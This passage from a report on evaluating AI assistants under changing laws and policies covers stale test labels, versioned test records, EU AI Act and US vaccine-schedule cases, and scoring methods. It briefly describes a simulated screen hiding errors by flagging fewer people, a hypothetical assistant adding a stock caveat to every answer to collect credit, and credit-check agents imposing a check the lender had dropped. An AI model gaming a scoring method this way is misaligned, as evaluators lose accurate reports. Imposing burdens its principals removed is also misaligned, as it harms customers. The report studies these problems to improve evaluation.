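With stale labels, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, even though 470 of them were the exactly correct screen. When the corrected screen rightly clears someone, the old labels count that as a missed flag, so the correct screen appears to perform worse. After a medium-sized change of scope, the screen still flagged 36.9% of the people it should have cleared when the labels were stale, compared with 2.0% when they were current. A company that uses an old test set to approve new versions of an assistant could make the same mistake, and versions that had adapted more fully to the new rules would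 score worse.

Dropping the test did not solve the problem. In the simulation, analysts review every flag but only 5% of cleared cases, so they see nearly all the false alarms but few of the people the screen wrongly cleared. The easiest way to reduce visible errors is therefore to flag fewer people. After the same change of scope, the false-alarm rate fell to 2.0%, as it should have, but the screen missed an average of 79.7% of the people it should have flagged.

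Even with current labels, the test rejected the correct replacement 24 times under the largest structural change, and five of the ten runs never recovered. Random errors in the simulated screen alone pushed the share of spoiled cases above the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% let all ten runs recover.

The data are synthetic, and the experiment contains no language model. The screen is a fixed rule with random errors, and the proposals come from a random search through a list that already includes the right answer. The labels are also correct only if the rule was encoded correctly. If staff typed 30% where the regulator had said 40%, the test would steer the screen towards 30%. Akhtyamov concedes that the absence of harmful approvals is weak evidence, because the cases used to look for harm came from the same stream as those used for approval, and the same program labelled both. All three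 changes also relaxed the rule. Under a stricter rule, the old screen would miss people, and analysts would see few of those errors.

The result on stale labels depends much less on these simplifications, because any kind of system that adapts correctly to new rules will score new errors on a test whose labels still follow the old ones.

### A versioned test record

An evaluator needs more than a question and an answer to relabel a case or score it under an earlier rule. The table shows records for two objections that German tenants sent by email. The labelling dates are invented. In March 2025, a labeller working from an old copy of the Civil Code marks both objections as invalid, and in May a colleague corrects the second label.

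| Field | December email | February email, first label | February email, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Tenant objects to termination by email | Tenant objects to termination by email | Tenant objects to termination by email |
| Fact date | 20 December 2024 | 20 February 2025 | 20 February 2025 |
| Jurisdiction | Germany | Germany | Germany |
| Rule version | Section 574b, written form | Section 574b, written form | Section 574b, text form |
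| Effective dates | Until 31 December 2024 | Until 31 December 2024 | From 1 January 2025 |
| Date of labelling | 3 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 | 12 May 2025 |
| Label | Invalid in form | Invalid in form | Valid in form |
| Reason | No handwritten signature | No handwritten signature | Email counts as text form under section 126b |
| Status | Current | Withdrawn 12 May 2025 | Current |

The December label is still current, even though its rule is no longer in force, because it is correct for its fact date. The first February label was wrong from the start. A simple program could have caught the mistake because the fact date is outside the effective dates. It would need to allow for transitional rules, such as the extra year for older commercial leases. The reason field should mention any transitional rules that apply.

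An evaluator can also use the reason field to find the cases that an amendment affects. A search for section 574b returns the tenants' objections but leaves out landlords' notices of termination, which keep their labels. The status field can also mark a label as disputed or dependent on unrecorded facts.

Researchers who build databases of law keep two kinds of date. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) uses "valid time" for the period in which a rule has legal effect and "transaction time" for the date on which the official system recorded it. For a test set, these correspond to the effective dates and the date of labelling. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a lookup that accepts both. With such a lookup, an evaluator could find that the February email was labelled "invalid" in the record as it stood on 1 April 2025 and "valid" in the record as it stood on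 1 June.

Evaluators need each label's effective dates to tell which law it reflects. They also need the date of labelling to reproduce an earlier published score or to work out which published scores relied on a label later found to be faulty.

Retroactive rules make it even more important to record when a new label became available. Suppose a legislature passes a tax rule in June that applies from January. A label written in March for events in February was correct at the time but is now wrong. Giving the old answer is a mistake in July, but it wasn't in March, and an evaluator needs the new label's date to treat the two answers differently.

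A new rule may also change the set of possible labels. When a category splits, *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a framework for recording the risks of AI systems, links each new category to the original. If a platform divided "medium risk" into two levels, an evaluator could merge them again to compare new results with old ones.

The test set as a whole needs a version number too. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that protect power grids, gets a new version when its labels, metrics or data splits change, but not when its maintainers add an optional test. If a revision affects only some parts, the other parts and their results keep the old version number. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends showing the version next to the benchmark's name wherever it appears. For a legal test, the name should also include the date of the law, since one evaluator could score an assistant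 on the law of 2024 and another on the law of 2026, both using the same release.

### Separating the effect of the rule from other changes

A score can change because the rule, the model, the cases or the judge (the person or program that marks the replies) has changed. An evaluator who has kept last year's replies can change one of these at a time.

| Step | Labels | Judge | Model | Cases | Score |
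|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's result | Old | Old | Old | Old | 90% |
| Update the labels | New | Old | Old | Old | 82% |
| Change the judge | New | New | Old | Old | 84% |
| Run the new model | New | New | New | Old | 91% |
| Use this year's cases | New | New | New | New | 88% |

In this sequence, the score rose seven points with the new model, fell eight with the rule change, rose two with the new judge and fell three with the new cases. A report that gave only the first and last scores would suggest that the assistant had become slightly worse.

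The order of the steps affects these figures. New labels lower an outdated model's score by eight points, but they would raise the score of a model that had already adapted by the same amount. The rule change therefore has no single effect on scores, so it is safer to score both models on both sets of labels and to report flipped and unflipped cases separately.

Xiao and Cai's audit shows how much changing the labels or judges can affect a score when the replies stay the same. In RuleArena Tax, a test based on US tax forms, the program that computed the reference answers had skipped an instruction to enter zero when a result was negative. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Haiku 5.5 went from 209 correct replies to 224 and Gemma 4 31B from 195 to 220, so Haiku's lead shrank from 14 cases to 4.

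A faulty scoring program distorted the results far more in a tax test from the LegalBench collection. It deleted decimal points, so it read a reply of $259,487.13 as almost 26 million dollars. After Xiao and Cai fixed this and a smaller fault in how the program handled answers of zero, the three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 correct replies out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the fix would have seen a large improvement in models that hadn't changed.

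Scoring methods can also differ in which cases they count. The official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a test on policy documents, ignores questions for which a model submitted no usable reply. Gemma gave no usable reply to 53 of 285 questions, and counting these as wrong lowered its score from 58.0% to 47.2%. Under the official program, a model could therefore appear to keep its accuracy after a rule change even if it failed to give a usable reply more often.

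Rescoring old replies is valid only if the models' input stays the same. If the prompt contains the text of the rule, or if the evaluator adds a fact date to the question, the models have to answer again. Prompts can also contain outdated answers. OpenExempt, a test on bankruptcy law, gives models some intermediate amounts that have already been calculated. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of its cases and recalculated those amounts, and Haiku's correct answers rose from 50 to 68. After a rule change, an evaluator should therefore check the questions as well as the answer key for old figures.

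The evaluator can separate the effect of new cases without rerunning the old model by scoring each type of case on its own and weighting the results by last year's shares. If 40% of tenants' objections arrived by email last year and 80% do now, weighting emails at 40% shows how the new model would have done on the old mix. This doesn't work for types of case that didn't exist last year, which need a separate score.

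Relabelling stored replies adds no random variation, and neither does changing the judge if the judge is an ordinary program. Running a model does add random variation, because the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The evaluator should therefore run the new model several times before treating a difference of two or three points as real.

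## How can correctness be scored while a rule is unsettled?

To use a versioned test record, an evaluator must know which version of a rule applies and from which day, but this may be uncertain for months at a time. A legislature may have adopted a rule that doesn't apply yet, or a court may have suspended one while it hears a challenge. Regulators may reinterpret a text that hasn't changed, or two respected bodies may give conflicting advice. Users still ask about the rule during these periods, so evaluators need a way to score the replies.

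### A rule adopted but not yet applicable

The EU's AI Act originally required providers of high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the act's Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

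According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery (2026), the Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Negotiators had reached a provisional deal on 7 May, which Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) warned was not yet binding law.

The Commission's original proposal didn't fix a start date. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's guide, explains that the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. If d is the day of that confirmation, the start date was

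min(d + 6 months, 2 December 2027)

A reply in December 2025 that the Commission wanted to delay the duties "until December 2027" would have been wrong, because the Commission's proposal allowed them to start sooner.

The table shows how the answer to "when must a credit-scoring provider comply?" depends on the day somebody asks.

| Day of the question | Date in law that day | State of the change |
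|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | 2 August 2026 | The Commission hasn't proposed one |
| 1 December 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Proposal with a conditional date |
| 15 May 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Provisional deal on a later date |
| 10 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Adopted, awaiting publication |
| 1 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | In force |

The row for 10 July is the hardest to label. The law in force that day still set the deadline at 2 August 2026, but no provider ever had to comply on that date. An evaluator who accepts only 2 August rewards an answer that would have led a lender to rush to meet a deadline that was about to be postponed. Accepting only 2 December 2027 relies on hindsight, because the old duties would have started on 2 August if publication had slipped by a few weeks. The best label for 10 July gives both dates and the event that determines which one applies. The test record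 therefore needs the date of the question, which can differ from both the fact date and the date of labelling.

Even the current date doesn't apply to every lender. A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a scoring system for private banks in 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to comply, so a test question that omits the launch date has no single right answer. The Omnibus also moved deadlines by different amounts. High-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, while providers of existing systems that generate synthetic content got only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking it. An assistant that has learned only that the EU "postponed the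 AI Act" will get some of these dates wrong.

### A relaxed policy awaiting internal approval

A company can create the same kind of gap between adopting a rule and applying it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a US consumer-credit product whose AI agents check applicants' identities. The compliance team changed the policy so that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra check. An automated feed delivered the new document, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept retrieving the old version and imposing the extra check.

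Internal auditors found the problem, which neither the agents nor the monitoring had flagged. Although the agents had been too careful, the auditors classed it as a control failure because customers still faced a burden that the lender had decided to drop. Guda and colleagues add that this might count as an unfair practice under consumer law. They don't report how long the gap lasted or how many people it affected, and they inconsistently describe the approval step as both a cause of the failure and a remedy introduced after it.

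Suppose 100 people apply during the delay and 30 of them are above the new threshold. An agent that gives everyone the extra check is right in all 100 cases under the approved version and in 70 under the compliance team's version. An agent that follows the pending document is right in 70 cases under the approved version and in all 100 under the compliance team's.

The second agent treats customers better, but it has acted on a document that nobody approved. It would also have followed a forgery or a draft delivered by mistake. It therefore makes sense to score the agent against the approved version, and to use the compliance team's version to score the lender's whole process, including the people who approve documents. An agent that follows the approved version then passes while the process fails, so the lender needs to speed up its approvals rather than retrain its model. Scoring only against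 the approved version would have hidden what the auditors found. The difference between the two versions resembles the gap between specified and required policy, except that the company had already written the correction.

Guda and colleagues propose referring these cases to a person as a third outcome. Their system would use the effective dates that the compliance team writes into each policy. It would treat a new version that has been delivered but not approved as a warning that the current one is about to lapse, and then refer the affected cases. The correct label for the 30 applicants becomes "refer", which neither version alone would produce.

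Under this fix, a referred case could wait up to a week for human review, whereas the automated route settled about four in five cases on the same day. An applicant might therefore prefer an unnecessary check to a referral. The system also has to identify the affected cases, which it can do only by comparing the two versions, and that means reading the unapproved one. This is probably acceptable if the comparison can trigger a referral but not a decision.

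### Applying restrictions at once

Another possible rule for such gaps is to apply new restrictions immediately but new permissions only after approval. The argument is that wrongly holding back usually does less harm than wrongly going ahead. For example, a guard model that blocks sales of a newly banned drug a day early costs a few sellers some income. But if a platform removes a drug from its banned list by mistake, a model that acts on the change immediately may allow sales that nobody can undo.

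In the identity-check case, however, this rule would have required the behaviour that the auditors criticised. The change relaxed a requirement, so the agents would have kept imposing the extra check while they waited for approval.

It is also often unclear which changes count as restrictions. Dropping an identity check gives applicants more freedom but removes a safeguard for the lender. The German tenancy amendment likewise gave tenants more freedom but removed one of the landlords' grounds for rejecting tenants' objections. An assistant that treated the amendment as a permission and waited to apply it would have given tenants wrong legal advice. The rule makes more sense for a company's own policies, because the company can decide in advance whose risk matters most, but even there a faulty restriction can cause immediate harm. If someone mistypes a refund period as 3 days instead of 30,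 the agent starts refusing valid refunds before anyone has read the change.

An evaluator can still use an unsettled rule where a company has adopted it. The label then depends on the date and on who gains and who loses from the change, so the record has to include both.

### A rule suspended by a court

On 5 January 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut the list of diseases it recommends vaccinating all children against from 18 to 11, according to HealthDay's *Federal Judge Pauses Kennedy's Changes to Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026). Hepatitis A and hepatitis B were among those removed. On 16 March federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule. He also suspended 13 appointments to the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, and all the votes its new members had taken, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization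 Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

The correct answer to "does the CDC recommend the hepatitis A vaccine for all children?" was therefore "yes" in December 2025, "no" in February 2026 and "yes" again in April. A model whose training data end in February would wrongly answer "no" in April, based on the January schedule, which is newer than the one in effect. An assistant that always trusts the most recent official document would make the same mistake.

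President Trump then issued two executive orders that complicated this further. Newsday (2026) reports that the first, in late May, told federal agencies to align their policies with the study behind the January cut. The second, on 10 August, set out "Gold Standard" recommendations that again covered 11 vaccines. An infectious-disease physician explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Executive Order on Vaccines Bypasses an Evidence‑Based Process* (2026) that such an order can't by itself change which vaccines are recommended or required. Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) adds that the order didn't immediately change what insurers must cover. The order gave the health department 90 days to develop policy proposals.

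The government didn't appeal against the suspension of the January schedule, so the schedule remains suspended even if the government wins its appeal over the committee appointments. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer asked the appeals court only to lift the block on those appointments. One judge remarked that Murphy's order didn't explain why blocking the appointees was justified.

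On the day of the hearing, the best label for the hepatitis A question was "yes, because a court has suspended the January change". The label should include an early recheck date, because the 90 days for the health department's proposals ran out on 8 November. The label for February stays "no", even though a court later suspended the January schedule.

Questions about the number of vaccines make poor test cases. Homeland Security Newswire says the January decision reduced the list from 17 diseases, while HealthDay says 18. An evaluator who asks "how many?" could mark a well-informed reply wrong only because it used a different count.

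### A text whose meaning is disputed

A regulator can withdraw its interpretation of a rule without changing the rule. US lenders that refuse credit have to give reasons that "relate to and accurately describe" the factors they actually considered. Guda and colleagues recount that in 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this requirement to AI. A lender could tick reasons on the sample form only if they reflected the factors its model had used. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the requirement stayed in the regulation.

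Suppose a model rejects an applicant mainly because of irregular deposits, and the closest reason on the lender's form is "insufficient income". Under the 2023 guidance, the lender was not allowed to tick that box. It probably still isn't, because the reason would be inaccurate, but the support for that answer has changed. A reply that cites the guidance as current reaches the right result for an outdated reason, and a test that marks only the result won't detect the error.

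The meaning of the law on credit discrimination is less settled. In 2026 the Bureau removed the "effects test" from its regulation. Under that test, a neutral rule could be discriminatory if it harmed a protected group more than others. The Bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise such claims. The change took effect on 21 July, but the Bureau can't rewrite the act itself, and lenders remain subject to similar state laws.

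The identity-checking system raises this problem. It requires applicants to have two working contact channels, such as a phone number and an email address, and about one in nine couldn't complete the process because they had only one. Guda and colleagues consider it unresolved whether this could be unlawful discrimination. If the lender asked an assistant whether it was, "no, the Bureau has abolished the effects test" would be too confident, and "yes, if it affects one group more" would be out of date as an account of the federal regulation. A sound label would attribute each position to its source and mention that state law may differ.

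Newly drafted law can have the same problem. The AI Act's exception for existing systems ends when their design undergoes "significant changes". The preamble of the amending regulation repeats those words, but also says that the exception lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged". A lender that makes a small adjustment to its system's design would keep the exception under the first wording but lose it under the second. The Act's article should prevail, because a preamble explains a regulation's provisions and can't override them. But an assistant that retrieved only the preamble would give a stricter answer and could quote official text to support it.

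### Two authorities that disagree

The August order on vaccines conflicts with the advice of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the US. The White House (2026) lists six vaccines, including those against rotavirus, influenza and hepatitis B, for "shared clinical decision-making", in which doctor and family decide case by case. The academy recommends several of these as routine, as epocrates' *New executive order sets federal childhood vaccine recommendations* (2026) notes.

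A parent who asks "should my baby have the rotavirus vaccine?" may want to know what the academy advises, what the president's order calls for, what the CDC's schedule recommends or what the research supports. An evaluator can look up the answers to the first three for a given date, and those answers can differ without any of them being wrong. A test set should include each of the three as a separate question that names the body.

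Research evidence doesn't depend on who has authority, so giving credit for "acknowledging the dispute" can do harm when a question is about evidence. Andrew Racine, the academy's president, told WFAE's *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (2026) that parents would ask whether the science had changed, and that it had not. The physician in Homeland Security Newswire likewise wrote that no new evidence had prompted the order. A reply such as "experts are divided on whether the vaccine is worthwhile" presents a disagreement about policy as one about evidence. It should lose marks, even though a marking scheme that rewards balance would give it credit.

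The order also advises replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with three separate ones once these are available in the country, which they currently aren't. An assistant that reported the recommendation without this condition could lead a parent to postpone the combined vaccine and wait for separate ones, which public health experts say could take years to arrive.

An organisation that uses an assistant may already have settled the conflict. More than 200 groups, including the American Medical Association, said after the January cut that they would follow the academy's schedule. If a clinic adopts that schedule as its policy, its assistant should book appointments by it, and the evaluator can score those bookings against one label. The assistant must still answer correctly if a parent asks what the federal government recommends.

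### One reply under four scoring methods

Suppose a lender asked on 10 July 2026 when the high-risk duties would apply to its new credit-scoring system, and an assistant replied: "From 2 August 2026. The EU has approved a delay to 2 December 2027, but it isn't in force yet." An evaluator could mark this in four ways:

- One dated label: the reply has to give the date in law on the day of the question, 2 August 2026.
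- Several acceptable labels: either date earns full marks.
- Credit for the condition: the reply earns a quarter of a mark each for the date in law, the new date, the status of the change, and the event that decides between the dates (whether the change enters into force before 2 August).
- Credit for referral: the reply earns a mark if it declines to give a date and sends the lender to a lawyer.

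The table compares this reply with three shorter ones.

| Reply | One dated label | Several labels | Condition | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates, delay not yet in force | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "2 August 2026" | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "2 December 2027" | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "The rules are changing, ask a lawyer" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The single dated label can't distinguish the full reply from a bare "2 August 2026", which could come from a model with no information about the delay. Such a label is still the best method when one answer applies on the day, as with the suspended vaccine schedule, provided the label reflects the suspension.

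If several labels count as correct, a model that picks one of two possible dates at random gets full marks. The problem is worse for agents, because an agent could require an extra identity check for one applicant, waive it for an identical applicant, and be marked correct both times. Accepting several labels works better for disputed interpretations, provided that a reply is marked correct only if it also says who holds the interpretation it gives.

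Giving credit for stating the condition ranks the four replies most sensibly, but an assistant could learn to add "a change may be pending" to every answer. Evaluators can counter this by asking the same question again for a day when the matter is settled, much as PolicyShiftBench pairs one image with two policies. On 1 August 2026, the correct reply gives 2 December 2027 and no longer describes the delay as pending. Giving credit only when the assistant answers correctly for both days removes the benefit of adding the same caveat every time.

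Credit for referral gives the highest mark to the least informative reply. The lender already knew that it could ask a lawyer, and it learned neither date. An evaluator can limit this by giving referral only part of a mark. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a referral earns r and a wrong answer loses k. An assistant that is right with probability p gains more from answering than from referring when

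p − k(1 − p) > r, which means p > (r + k) / (1 + k)

If a referral earns half a mark and a wrong answer loses nothing, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses a full mark, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The evaluator should therefore base these marks on the real consequences, such as a week's delay for a credit applicant. The formula treats answering and referring as alternatives, but the most useful reply on 10 July would have given both dates and then suggested a lawyer.

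### Referrals counted as successes

The US tax agency, for example, doesn't separate referrals from answers. Its department for unpaid taxes runs chat services that include a scripted chatbot and live chats with staff. An audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), found that the agency had never assessed whether these services were accurate or effective, although it had made live chat permanent in 2025.

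After each live chat, staff record an outcome code. They use one code, "resolved or deflected", both when they answered the taxpayer's question and when they sent the taxpayer to another part of the agency. A count of these codes therefore doesn't show how many people got an answer, or how many got a correct one.

The records were also unreliable. They showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. For 2023 and 2024 they contained 635,684 outcome codes but only 613,056 chats, because staff had entered several codes for some chats and none for others. The chatbot asked users whether its information had helped and told them the agency was collecting their responses, but officials admitted that they neither collected nor reviewed them. Even reliable ratings would have been weak evidence of accuracy, because a taxpayer who gets last year's rule in a clear,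 friendly reply has no reason to complain.

TIGTA ran its own test of the chatbot in March 2025. Of 206 scripted paths through a conversation, 29 had responses that needed improvement, for example because a link was broken or a form came without instructions. TIGTA also tried 53 search terms, such as "Debit Card", and the chatbot failed to recognise or adequately answer 44 of them. The agency said it had since corrected the links and responses. The chatbot doesn't use generative AI, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a language model would do.

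TIGTA's examples concern whether taxpayers could find and use information. A response could meet both criteria and still state a rule that Congress had since changed. To detect such errors, the agency would need its own versioned test set, organised by tax year.
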